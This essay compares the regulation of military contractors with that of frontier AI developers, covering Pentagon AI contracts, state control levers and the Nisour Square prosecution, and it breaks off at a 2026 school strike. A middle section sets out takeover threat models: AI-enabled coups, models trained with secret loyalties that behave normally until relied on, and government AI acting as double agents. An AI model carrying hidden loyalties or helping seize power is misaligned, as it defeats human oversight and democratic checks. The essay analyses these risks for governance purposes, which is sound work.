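# Private firms with strategic power: what the regulation of military contractors teaches about frontier AI developers

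## Private military companies and frontier AI developers: the basic facts

Private military and security companies (PMSCs, or "contractors") are registered businesses that sell armed protection, combat, training, intelligence or logistics in or near armed conflicts. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Armed forces buy from both. Governments have spent decades trying to control contractors through criminal courts, lawsuits, licences, treaties, voluntary codes and the terms of their own contracts. Governments now face some of the same problems with AI developers, whose products may one day affect the outcome of a war far more than hired guards have.

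### What contractors do

In 2008 seventeen governments, led by Switzerland and helped by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), agreed on a non-binding text about states' duties toward contractors. The published version, the ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009), defines a private military and security company (PMSC) as any private business that provides military or security services, whatever it calls itself. Its examples are armed guarding of people, convoys and buildings; maintaining and operating weapons systems; detaining prisoners; and advising or training local forces. Most writers also count firms that feed troops and truck their supplies. A few companies have fought in combat.

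Rulers have hired soldiers since ancient times, but private military companies are recent. Veterans of Britain's Special Air Service set up one of the earliest, WatchGuard International, in 1965. The industry grew quickly after the Cold War, when governments cut their armies and many trained soldiers looked for work. Executive Outcomes, a South African company, fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone in the mid-1990s, while American firms such as Military Professional Resources Inc. sold training and advice. By 2009, according to the ICRC, some companies had well over 10,000 employees.

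The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan then made contractors a normal part of how America fought. In March 2011, the US Defense Department had 155,000 contractor staff and 145,000 uniformed personnel in the two countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors in Afghanistan and Iraq*. Contractors were 52 per cent of its workforce there. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2021) puts contractors at half or more of the American presence for much of the period from 2007 to 2020.

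The Wartime Contracting Commission, an official US inquiry that reported to Congress in 2011, gave a higher number, more than 260,000. According to a passage of its final report reprinted by HuffPost, that figure is for 2010 and includes people working for the State Department and the US Agency for International Development, which explains most of the difference. The commission expected spending on contracts and grants in the two wars to pass $206 billion by the end of September 2011. All of these contractor counts include cooks, drivers, mechanics and interpreters, so they are a good measure of how far the United States depended on private labour, but not of how many armed contractors it hired.

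People often call all of this mercenary work. A mercenary, in the everyday sense, is a person who fights for pay in somebody else's war. A PMSC is a lasting business with an address, a payroll, insurers and usually a government among its clients, and most of its staff may never fire a shot. Some critics think "contractor" is only a polite word for "mercenary", and they have good reason, given firms such as Executive Outcomes or Russia's Wagner Group. The difference still matters in practice to a regulator, because a registered company can lose its licence, its reputation and future contracts.

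### The monopoly on force

The best-known definition of a state comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who in 1919 described it as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. A state can hold this monopoly and still allow private guards, as long as it has the final say over who may use force and for what purpose. An armed guard at a bank, for example, acts lawfully because the state allows it, sets the limits and can withdraw its permission.

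Selling force in a war zone strains that arrangement. A soldier answers to a chain of command and to military law, while a contractor answers to an employer, which answers to a client who can demand only what the contract provides. In *Did AI Break the Code?* (2025), the legal scholar Asaf Lubin describes the guards who worked in Baghdad two decades ago as having authority that came from a contract and not from an oath. The same company may work for a different client next year. A government that hires contractors can also commit more people to a war than its troop numbers show, which makes it harder for a legislature to know what it has approved.

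There is no agreement on what to do about this. The governments that wrote the Montreux Document declined to say whether states should use contractors, and instead restated the law that applied to this existing practice. Others worry that regulation makes the industry look respectable. Defence in Depth's *A step too far* (2022) warned that changes to the industry's code of conduct could unintentionally help to privatise war and erode the government monopoly on it.

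Lubin asks whether some functions should be for sale at all. A United Nations working group's draft of March 2025 would prohibit states from contracting out combat, detention and interrogation. Lubin notes that earlier versions of the list also included intelligence collection, police powers and the transfer of military knowledge. Intelligence collection is no longer on the list, and the Pentagon has since asked AI developers to build tools for intelligence and other fields.

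### Three states and one contract

A contractor's work often involves several countries, which the Montreux Document names by role. The contracting state hires the firm, and the territorial state is where the firm operates. The home state is where the firm is registered or, if its main management is in a different country, that country.

Suppose a company registered in Britain takes a contract from the United States to guard supply convoys in Iraq. The United States is the contracting state, Iraq is the territorial state and Britain is the home state. One country can hold two of these roles, as the United States does when it hires an American firm. Now suppose one of the guards, a South African, shoots dead a driver who came too close to the convoy. Iraqi police are nearest, but Iraq may have agreed not to try foreign contractors. American statutes may not cover a foreigner working for a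 foreign company. The company is in Britain, but the witnesses and physical evidence that British prosecutors would need are in Iraq. The driver's family might be able to sue if a court agreed to hear the case.

If all these routes fail, there is an accountability gap, meaning that serious harm has occurred and nobody can in practice make any person, firm or state answer for it. Such a gap can exist even where the law applies. The ICRC and the Swiss government published the Montreux Document partly to correct the belief that contractors work in a legal vacuum, and its first half lists duties that states already had. Enforcing legal duties can still take a long time, as it did after guards from the American firm Blackwater killed seventeen Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007.

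### What frontier AI developers sell

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained system that can write, program, analyse documents and images, and carry out long tasks with little supervision. "Frontier" models are the most capable at a given time, so the list of companies that make them changes. In late 2026 the leading companies are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini, from its DeepMind laboratory). The Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also includes xAI, which makes Grok. China's leading laboratories work under closer state direction, though the essay reports no evidence that they are deeply involved with the Chinese military.

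Other technology companies sell to armed forces but are not frontier developers. PAX's *When algorithms go to war*, a Dutch peace organisation's survey of military contracts, puts Palantir and Anduril in a separate category of arms companies backed by venture capital. Palantir's Maven system, which American forces use in operations, runs on models from frontier developers.

The American contracts are the best documented. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which the news site The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making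 and "warfighting", and these prototypes became the basis of tools on the department's classified networks. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle 2026) reports that the military also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline a request.

Much of the everyday use is office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It offered Gemini first and added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military's work has probably changed less than one would expect from the number of users. One official said they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at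 home as in four hours on government systems, where staff could not yet build AI agents (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Selling a model to an army is more like military contracting than it may appear. *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies* (Mouratidi, 2026) points out that models need continual monitoring and retraining as conditions in a conflict change, so the buyer is paying more for a service than for a finished product, and the supplier's engineers end up working inside military organisations. During the Vietnam War, IBM reportedly posted 250 employees to Southeast Asia to install and maintain data-processing equipment for American forces. More recently, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, according to The Cairo Review.

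The three state roles apply here too. When an American developer sells to the Pentagon, the United States is both the home state and the contracting state. The territorial state is harder to identify. If a model in an American data centre helps to pick a target abroad, the harm occurs in a country where the developer may have no staff or office. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) warns of "significant new risks for accountability" from AI in targeting, and its signatories want companies and states to stop supplying AI for that purpose.

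Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes" and in March 2026 designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. The designation rested on two laws. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other by two votes to one in September. Anthropic wanted tighter limits than its customer did, which does not fit the usual picture of a contractor who goes too far. Any regulation that relies on the government to restrain its suppliers has to allow for that possibility.

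### Decisive capability

Many people in governments and AI companies expect these models to have uses well beyond office work. A decisive capability is one that lets its holder overpower rivals, including states, in military, cyber or economic contests. A model that found flaws in any opponent's networks faster than the opponent could repair them would probably qualify. A model that put its owner years ahead of everyone else in weapons research might also qualify.

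Anthropic's Mythos model shows why the idea is now discussed outside speculative writing. The company withheld it from the general public because of its cyber capabilities, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Reports in June 2026, relayed by The Cairo Review, suggested that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Mythos is a powerful tool for cyber operations, but that is still far from being able to override China.

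Not everyone accepts that AI belongs in this category. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because the same processors are used for video games, logistics and medical imaging. The Cairo Review essay raises the political objection that when leaders of AI companies call their products strategically decisive, they strengthen the case for the state to take control of them and give Beijing grounds to treat American developers as part of a weapons programme. In mid-2026, the essay judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was yet at the point of seizing its leading laboratories, though both were much closer than two years before.

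### Why the contractor record is useful

Military contractors and AI developers are different businesses, but contractors are worth studying because governments, courts and the industry have already tried many ways of regulating them, and in some cases researchers have measured the results. The questions are which of these methods changed what contractors did, and whether they would also change what AI developers do. A rule that worked on contractors might not work on AI developers. It may have worked because contractors depended on a few government clients, for instance, and a company with hundreds of millions of private customers may not face the same pressure.

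Several people have already proposed borrowing from the contractor rules. The Stimson Center's *Private Actors, State Responsibility* (2024), a case study from a Washington think tank, recommends a similar model for cyberspace, with a standing forum of states, companies and civil society groups, a code of conduct for private actors, and monitoring like the outside audits that security companies undergo. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which governments, companies and civil society groups formed in 2013 to oversee the private security industry's code, held an expert workshop in March 2025 on how the rules for private security should adapt to new technology. ICoCA's *Technology, Accountability and Governance* summarises the discussion. Writing for ICoCA's blog that July, Lubin proposed that the code cover companies according to the effects of what they sell and impose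 duties from the design stage onward.

These proposals mostly concern hackers, surveillance vendors and security firms that have taken up AI, not the companies that train general-purpose models. Mouratidi extends them, at least to companies that supply military AI, and finds a partial fit. No treaty directly binds either contractors or AI suppliers, and the industry code arguably covers both, since its wording includes "operational and logistical support" for armed forces. But its drafters were thinking of armed people on the ground. An AI supplier's most important decisions concern data, software and interfaces, and its engineers may make them in peacetime, in another country, before anyone has chosen a target.

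## Where each kind of firm gets its power, and who can take it away

A regulator has power over a company when it controls something the company cannot operate without, such as government contracts. Whether a licence or a code of conduct would work on AI developers therefore depends partly on what developers need and who supplies it.

Military contractors and frontier AI developers both need revenue, inputs such as staff and equipment, legal permission and a good reputation. But a firm that can easily move abroad may escape a regulator who controls all of these.

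| | Military contractor | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Mostly governments, plus clients such as oil companies | Investors and a very large private market, with governments as one customer among many |
| Inputs | Former soldiers and weapons | Advanced chips, electricity and researchers |
| Legal permission | Usually needed to enter a country and carry weapons there | Mostly not needed in America to train or release a model |
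| Reputation | Matters most to the officials who award contracts | Matters to customers, staff, investors and governments, who may want opposite things |
| Ability to relocate | High, because the firm is mainly its people | Low for data centres, high for a copied model |

### What each kind of firm needs

Governments that hire contractors have usually had many to choose from. *Public War, Private Soldiers* counts 630 private companies in American-occupied Iraq. Tzifakis (2012), in *Contracting out to Private Military and Security Companies*, advises states to preserve this choice by avoiding monopoly suppliers and opening every security contract to competing bids. But governments sometimes give it up by signing long contracts that give one company a near-monopoly. Warner (2009), in *Private Military and Security Companies and the State*, a thesis written at the Canadian Forces College, describes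 British deals lasting ten to forty years in which a company buys military equipment and leases it back to the Ministry of Defence.

AI developers depend much less on any government's money than military contractors do. The Pentagon's agreements with them are small compared with their costs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that training a single frontier model would soon cost billions of dollars. Anthropic kept releasing models after the Pentagon shut it out of military contracts, whereas a guarding company that lost its main government client would probably shrink or close.

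Contractors' most valuable input is people whom states have trained. According to Warner, British and American firms relied heavily on former special forces soldiers and advertised the fact. They offered American special forces $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with base pay of about $50,000. States made some effort to keep these soldiers. The British army raised its specialists' pay by half in 2006, and between 2001 and 2003 the American military used "stop-loss" orders to keep people in service past the end of their term. Departures returned to their earlier rate once the military relaxed the orders. A state can delay a soldier's exit or outbid the firm, but it cannot take back the training, and the firm can recruit elsewhere. In *Military Contractors & the American Way of War*, Avant and de Nevers (2011) count companies' ability to recruit expertise quickly from around the world among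 the industry's benefits.

Chips are much easier to control than former soldiers. Belfield points out that only one to three companies can do the work at many steps in the AI supply chain, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield also estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Nobody could hide a training run that large, and a government could refuse chips to any developer that broke its rules. The argument assumes that progress keeps depending on more computing power. Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken the argument, and algorithms have improved quickly since.

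Of an AI developer's inputs, researchers most resemble special forces soldiers because they are scarce, well paid and free to leave. This limits both the companies, whose staff may rebel against defence work, and any state that wants to take a company over.

The two industries currently differ most in whether firms need legal permission to operate. A contractor usually needs a state's consent to work and carry weapons on its territory, even if weak states enforce this badly. An American developer needs no comparable approval to train a model or sell it at home. The Cairo Review reports that a presidential order of June 2026 specifically rejected a licensing scheme for frontier models.

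Reputation influences contractors, at least those that want respectable clients. *A Wolf By the Ears*, a study of American policy from 2003 to 2013, argues that many firms became "self-regulating dogs of war" to stay viable in the market. But firms can also influence the people who judge them. Blackwater hired Cofer Black, a former head of the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, and other senior CIA officers. Warner cites research by the political scientist Andrea Schneiker, which found that the industry had helped to draft the American laws meant to control it. AI developers can gain the same kind of influence, probably more easily, because so few people outside the companies understand the newest models.

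A military contractor has few physical assets to move if it relocates abroad. When South Africa disbanded its 32 Battalion, former members re-formed as private companies. American firms could get round limits on the number of American contractors by hiring people from other countries. An AI developer depends on data centres, power supplies and cloud companies that it could not easily replace elsewhere. However, its staff could move abroad, and a copy of its model could be taken there.

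### Functional, political and social control

Dependence explains whether a state can influence a firm, but not what the state gains or loses by relying on one. The political scientist Deborah Avant studied the gains and losses in *The Market for Force* (2005). In the chapter *Private security and the control of force*, Avant observes that optimists and pessimists about contractors disagree partly because they mean different things by "control", and distinguishes three meanings.

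Functional control is about whether a force can defend the state's interests. Political control is about who decides when and where to use it. Social control is about whether its use fits the values of the society it serves, such as respect for human rights and the laws of war.

Hiring a contractor can improve one kind of control and damage another. In 1994 the American executive branch helped arrange for Military Professional Resources Inc. to train Croatia's army despite an arms embargo. Warner gives this as a case of the executive getting round Congress. The firm added to what American foreign policy could achieve, so functional control arguably rose, while political control moved from the legislature to a few officials. Similarly, Congress can cap the number of troops in a war, but it had no such cap on contractors in Iraq, and their number rose from 20,000 in 2004 to 190,000 in 2008.

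In *State capacity and contracting for security*, Avant expects the effects of outsourcing to depend on how good a state's own forces already are. A strong state, Avant argues, can supervise a contract because it has the officials and institutions to do so, but it also has a good army, so it should usually lose some efficiency or responsiveness by outsourcing work that the army already does. It may gain abilities that its army lacks, at a higher cost. A weak state may gain more in the short run, since a private firm might be far better than anything the state has, but the arrangement is also risky because the state cannot supervise the firm.

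The United States has the world's strongest army, but the leading American AI models all come from companies. When the United States buys frontier AI, it is in some ways in the position of Avant's weak state, because the private product is much better than its own and it may lack the expertise to check what it is getting. Unlike a weak state, it still has courts, auditors and experienced procurement staff.

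In Avant's terms, Anthropic reduced the government's political control when it held to its two limits on the Pentagon's use of its technology, because a private company was limiting what elected leaders could order. Anyone who thinks the forbidden uses violate democratic values could count the same refusal as a gain in social control. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* (2026) accepts the Pentagon's view that the company makes the product and the government decides how to use it, but only at the present level of the technology and where the military answers to elected civilians. It argues that governments will need to be more than customers and occasional regulators as AI spreads through security and civil life.

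In *Market mechanisms and the diffusion of control over force*, Avant concludes that the market for force strengthened functional control in some cases and weakened it in others, with similarly mixed effects on the fit between violence and social values. Avant and de Nevers later called the American record "a mixed bag". Avant's research therefore does not support a general verdict for or against private firms.

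### Who pays for the power

Avant's chapter *Private financing for security and the control of force* also treats private payment for security as a separate problem from private delivery. A private guard paid by a government gets his authority from that government and loses it when the contract ends, but the government may have little say over a guard paid by an oil company. BP hired the British firm Defence Systems Ltd to protect its sites in Colombia, and according to Warner the security firm later became involved with paramilitary groups accused of killing civilians.

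Most contractors that worked for the American military had power only because their client gave them a mission, access to bases and often some protection from local courts, all of which it could withdraw. Even Wagner, whose fighters marched towards Moscow in 2023, had relied on the Russian state for money and ammunition. By contrast, private investors and customers paid for frontier developers' models, which existed before the Pentagon signed any contracts for them. The government can cancel a contract, but the models remain as capable as they were.

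### Fewer firms, less visible harm

Because there are so few frontier developers, they are easier to monitor but harder to punish. Belfield thought that international rules could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, which is far easier than watching hundreds of security firms in a war zone. But a government that punishes one developer has few other suppliers. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI when it fell out with Anthropic. It could not have done so if Anthropic's models had been a year ahead of everyone else's, or if all four companies had refused the same request.

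Harm by contractors is also easier to see than harm by AI developers, though the difference is easy to exaggerate. A shooting in a city square leaves bodies, bullets and witnesses. But the public knew little about the industry as a whole. By mid-2008, 1,350 contractors had died supporting American operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Warner notes that these deaths got much less publicity than those of 4,673 service members. Companies could also have details blacked out of public records by calling them commercially sensitive.

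Misuse of a model may leave no visible trace. Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) explains that general-purpose models are easy to move from civilian to military work. A model built for customer support can analyse intelligence, and computers reserved for climate research can run simulations for war planning. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, was writing about how rival states judge each other's intentions, but a domestic regulator has the same difficulty. An inspector who finds a model on a server learns very little about its use, whereas the purpose of a crate of rifles is roughly clear.

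AI developers also face a risk of theft that has no real equivalent among contractors. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The owner may not notice if someone copies the file. In 2024, Belfield reported that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. Keeping out a capable state requires the fourth or fifth.

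Once a copy of an AI model leaves its developer's control, nobody can recall it. A government that withdraws a security firm's licence can get its guards off the streets within days, but an order to an AI developer has no effect on a copy on someone else's computers. A thief would still need chips, and many of them to run the model at scale, so hardware controls keep some value after a theft, though much less if the thief is a state with its own data centres. Rules that apply before training and release therefore matter more for AI than they did for contractors, whose licences and contracts a government could cancel after something went wrong.

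### Could a developer rival a state?

Some people think an AI developer could overpower the United States, which no private military company ever came close to doing. The blog Planned Obsolescence makes the case from the speed of AI research. The top companies have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. If AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, each month will bring much more progress than it does now, so a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. The leading company's systems might then find flaws, run frauds or design weapons faster than any human institution or rival AI could respond.

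The police and the army would need that company's AI to defend themselves, including against the company. In the blog's words, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company had trained its AI to put its chief executive's orders above the law, the government's AI systems would in effect be double agents. Alternatively, the company might keep its best system to itself and use it to develop its own weapons.

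*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how such a lead could become political power. Anyone seizing a government has always needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to carry out orders, and some coups have failed because they refused. AI systems able to do the same work would make their cooperation unnecessary. A leader might openly replace staff with AI loyal to one person. Somebody inside a developer might train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until armies and ministries depended on it. A small group might also keep for itself the systems best at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

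Companies already decide who gets their strongest models, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos to selected organisations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for stronger controls once a model passes set thresholds in cyber, biological or chemical capability, or in the ability to improve AI. The Cairo Review argues that a company that withholds a model this way has already accepted the main premise for state control, namely that some capabilities are too important to treat as ordinary products.

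Anthropic's choice of who received its dangerous hacking tool affected the security of banks, hospitals and governments that were not on the list. Private companies do not normally make that sort of decision alone. The restriction also gave outsiders less chance to find out what the model could do, which is one of the conditions that Davidson and colleagues worry about. Withholding the tool is hardly evidence of a plan to seize power, though, and Anthropic offered to help the government defend against it.

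### What states still control

States have strong ways to counter this power. A developer's AI runs on chips in buildings that the state can locate and that draw power from a grid. Police can enter the buildings, courts can freeze the company's money and jail its executives, and officials can have the electricity cut off. The company has no army to resist them. The Cairo Review points out that it also needs the government's help with chips, power, building permits and access to foreign markets.

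In 2026 the American government used some of this power against Anthropic's Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 meant for the public. Officials temporarily restricted access to the model because they believed somebody had found a "jailbreak", a way around its safeguards. An essay in The Cairo Review, citing public reports, said Amazon Web Services had alerted them. The government gave no details, and Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The essay found no settled answer to who had the authority to decide, and suggested that the agencies, the companies and the White House had improvised.

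The episode shows that a government can interfere quickly with a leading developer's model even without clear rules. It also shows that cloud companies may act as a kind of regulator, because they host the models and can see some of what happens to them. No contractor in Iraq depended on a single private company in quite this way.

But these powers work only if officials know that they need to use them, and act in time. A company that kept its best system internal might give them little warning. A government whose army, tax office and cyber defences all ran on one company's AI also could not switch it off without disabling itself. The argument that developers could rival states therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If it improves gradually, governments will probably see a dangerous lead coming and have years to find other suppliers or change the law, but they may not if the decisive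 change takes a few months. Nobody has shown convincingly which is more likely, though for now states clearly have more power than developers.

### Takeover short of nationalisation

Nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company, would directly address the worry about private power, and the idea has some surprising support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that it "might be better" if building artificial general intelligence were a government project, according to The Strategist. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

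The Cairo Review thinks an outright American takeover unlikely without a crisis, and describes a series of smaller steps:

- **Visibility.** Developers report large training runs and security incidents, and let officials test their models.
- **Conditional permission.** The government gains a say over who may use certain models, when a company may release them and whether it may publish their weights.
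- **Operational integration.** Developers do classified work in secure facilities, and the government can direct some of their computing capacity or give them priority for chips and power.
- **Nationalisation.** The state takes ownership, probably only after the other steps have failed or something has gone badly wrong.

The United States had begun the first step by mid-2026. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. The June 2026 order set up a voluntary 30-day process for developers to show the government new models before release, with protection for their secrets, but the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believed the government now expected early access. If every developer feels obliged to join, a voluntary system is close to a compulsory one, but it gives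 the companies fewer legal protections. The restriction on Fable 5 went further and belongs to the second step.

According to the essay, four kinds of event could push Washington towards greater control. A model might cross an obvious danger threshold, officials might learn too late about a major advance, the armed forces might become so dependent on a model that they demand guaranteed access to it, or China might make a breakthrough. Full government ownership would still raise constitutional questions and disputes over compensation, patents and liability that would take a long time to settle. The likelier outcome, according to the essay, resembles the existing defence industry, with private owners, security clearances, compulsory reporting and government priority in an emergency. Part-ownership is another possibility. In June 2026 President Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the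 leading laboratories, and the government had already bought into the chipmaker Intel.

China has less need to take over its AI developers because it can influence them through model registration, data rules, procurement, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance from officials. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". A takeover in either China or America could drive away the engineers who make a laboratory valuable. In America, it could also lead foreign customers who fear sudden restrictions from Washington to switch to openly available Chinese models.

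State control would also leave part of the coup problem unsolved. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state and military officials as well as company executives. A president with sole command of the most capable AI could use it to escape the same checks. Among other remedies, they propose spreading access to the strongest systems among several institutions and having outsiders examine models for hidden loyalties. A government that took over a laboratory would need both safeguards as much as a private owner does.

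## Criminal responsibility when a contractor or an AI system kills

A government can put pressure on a company by cancelling its contract, and it can also use criminal law to send the company's staff to prison. The best-documented attempt to prosecute contractors followed a shooting in Baghdad in 2007. American prosecutors needed seven years to convict four guards, and six years later the president pardoned them all.

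### The shooting in Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007 a car bomb exploded near an American diplomat whom Blackwater was protecting under a State Department contract. A support team of nineteen Blackwater guards had orders to meet the diplomat's escort at a checkpoint. According to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Nicholas Slatten*, the team's leader ignored the orders and took the guards to Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle, to block traffic.

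One of the guards there, Nicholas Slatten, shot dead a medical student named Ahmed Haithem Ahmed Al-Rubia'y. The rest of the convoy then fired machine guns and grenades into the crowded junction for about twenty minutes, according to a trial judge's 2019 opinion in *United States v. Slatten*. The guards said they had come under attack. The criminal case covered fourteen of the seventeen deaths that Human Rights Watch (2008) counted.

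### Immunity from Iraqi law

Iraqi courts were the obvious place for a trial, but Order 17 of the Coalition Provisional Authority (2004), the American-led occupation government, was an obstacle. The Authority issued the final version on 27 June 2004, a day before it handed power to an Iraqi government. A clause quoted by CBS News made foreign contractors immune from Iraqi legal process for anything they did under the terms of their contracts.

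A contractor's own government could decide whether Iraq could try him. If it certified that he had acted within his contract, Iraqi courts had to accept this as "conclusive evidence". An Iraqi prosecutor might have argued that the immunity did not cover shooting bystanders, because no contract told guards to do that, but the certificate would have settled the question. The order was still in force in January 2008, when, according to Human Rights Watch, about 48,000 people worked for private security firms in Iraq. From January 2009 a new agreement with Washington gave Iraq jurisdiction over contractors working for American forces, but not over the earlier killings at Nisour Square.

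### Doubts about American law

Most American criminal law does not apply abroad. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) of 2000 lets federal courts try civilians for serious crimes committed abroad if they were employed by the armed forces or accompanying them. At first, the only contractors it covered were the Defense Department's. Some civilian interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison worked under an Interior Department contract, and after the abuses there Congress extended the law in 2004. It now also covers other agencies' contractors, but only where their work relates to supporting the Defense Department's mission.

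Blackwater's guards worked for the State Department. Their lawyers argued that guarding diplomats was part of diplomacy, not of the military's mission. Prosecutors replied that the military's mission in Iraq included rebuilding the country, and that soldiers would have had to escort the diplomats if Blackwater had not. The D.C. Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted the prosecutors' argument. In their petition to the Supreme Court, *Slough v. United States* (2018), the defence lawyers called this reading of the law "virtually boundless". On 14 May 2018, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (SCOTUSblog, *Slough v. United States*, 2018).

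American courts took more than ten years to settle whether they could try these guards. Even after the ruling, a contractor who guards an aid project in a country where America has few troops, for example, could still argue that the work has nothing to do with the Defense Department.

### Compelled statements

The case nearly collapsed because of statements the guards gave to State Department investigators soon after the shooting. The guards had a written promise that their answers would not be used in a criminal case, but they could lose their jobs if they refused to answer. American courts treat a statement given under threat of dismissal as compelled, and the constitutional right against self-incrimination bars prosecutors from using it or any evidence they derive from it.

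In December 2008 the Justice Department charged five guards with manslaughter. A sixth, Jeremy Ridgeway, pleaded guilty and agreed to testify. On 31 December 2009 Judge Ricardo Urbina threw out the charges against the five because prosecutors had built their case on the compelled statements. Vice President Joe Biden went to Baghdad the next month and promised an appeal. In April 2011 the appeals court revived the case, ruling that Urbina should have examined the evidence piece by piece and excluded only what the statements had tainted.

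The State Department wanted to find out quickly what its guards had done, so it promised them immunity, which damaged a prosecution that nobody had yet planned. Any government that investigates its own supplier runs this risk. An agency that questions a software company's engineers after an accident might make the same mistake unless it involves prosecutors from the start.

### Convictions, sentences and pardons

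A new team of prosecutors dropped the case against one of the five guards and charged the other four again in October 2013. By then the time limit for charging Slatten with manslaughter had passed, so they charged him with murder, which has no time limit. In October 2014 a jury convicted Slatten of first-degree murder and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of voluntary manslaughter, attempted manslaughter and a firearms offence.

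The firearms offence carried a minimum of thirty years because the guards had used machine guns. Congress had written that penalty with armed criminals in mind, but the government had expected these men to carry such weapons. In August 2017 the appeals court ruled two to one that applying the minimum to them was cruel and unusual punishment. The court also ordered a new trial for Slatten, because the first jury had not heard that another guard had told investigators he himself had fired first. Slatten's second trial ended without a verdict, and a third jury convicted him of murder in December 2018.

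| Guard | Sentence in April 2015 | Sentence in 2019, after the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Slatten | Life | Life |
| Paul Slough | 30 years and a day | 15 years |
| Evan Liberty | 30 years and a day | 14 years |
| Dustin Heard | 30 years and a day | 12 years and 7 months |

On 22 December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four, including Slatten, whom his Justice Department had retried two years earlier. The White House cited their military service and said the lead Iraqi investigator might have had ties to insurgents. The United Nations working group on mercenaries said the pardons violated America's obligations under international law.

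### What Congress changed

Congress had already tried to bring contractors under military law. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs American soldiers, had long covered civilians accompanying the armed forces "in time of war", but courts applied this only to wars that Congress had formally declared. In 2006 Congress added "contingency operations", which included the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

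The change has had little effect. The Supreme Court had limited military trials of civilians in the 1950s and 1960s, and commanders apparently did not want to test the limits of those rulings. The first contractor convicted under the new wording was an Iraqi-Canadian interpreter, who was sentenced to five months in 2008 after a stabbing. It was also unclear whether the State Department's guards were "accompanying" an army.

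The simpler remedy was to rewrite MEJA to cover everyone working for any American agency abroad. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so in October 2007, weeks after Nisour Square, but the Senate never voted on it. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative David Price proposed a broader Civilian Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act in 2010 and several times afterwards. The bill stalled, partly over how to treat intelligence agencies, and no version has become law. The State Department reformed its own contracts more quickly.

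### Four conditions for a conviction

To convict somebody of a killing abroad, prosecutors need an identifiable suspect, proof of a guilty state of mind, a court with jurisdiction and a government willing to bring the case and let the result stand. The Nisour Square case met the first two requirements better than most killings in a war. The suspects all belonged to one convoy, many people had watched them shoot, and some of their colleagues testified against them. Jurisdiction was in doubt for a decade. The government pursued the case under three presidents, but the third, Donald Trump, pardoned the four guards convicted at trial.

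The prosecutors also charged only individual guards for the shooting, not Blackwater itself or the managers who had hired, trained and supervised them.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that teachers had already begun calling parents to collect their children because of bombing in Tehran. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged thirteen or under. The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base but had been fenced off from it more than a decade earlier.

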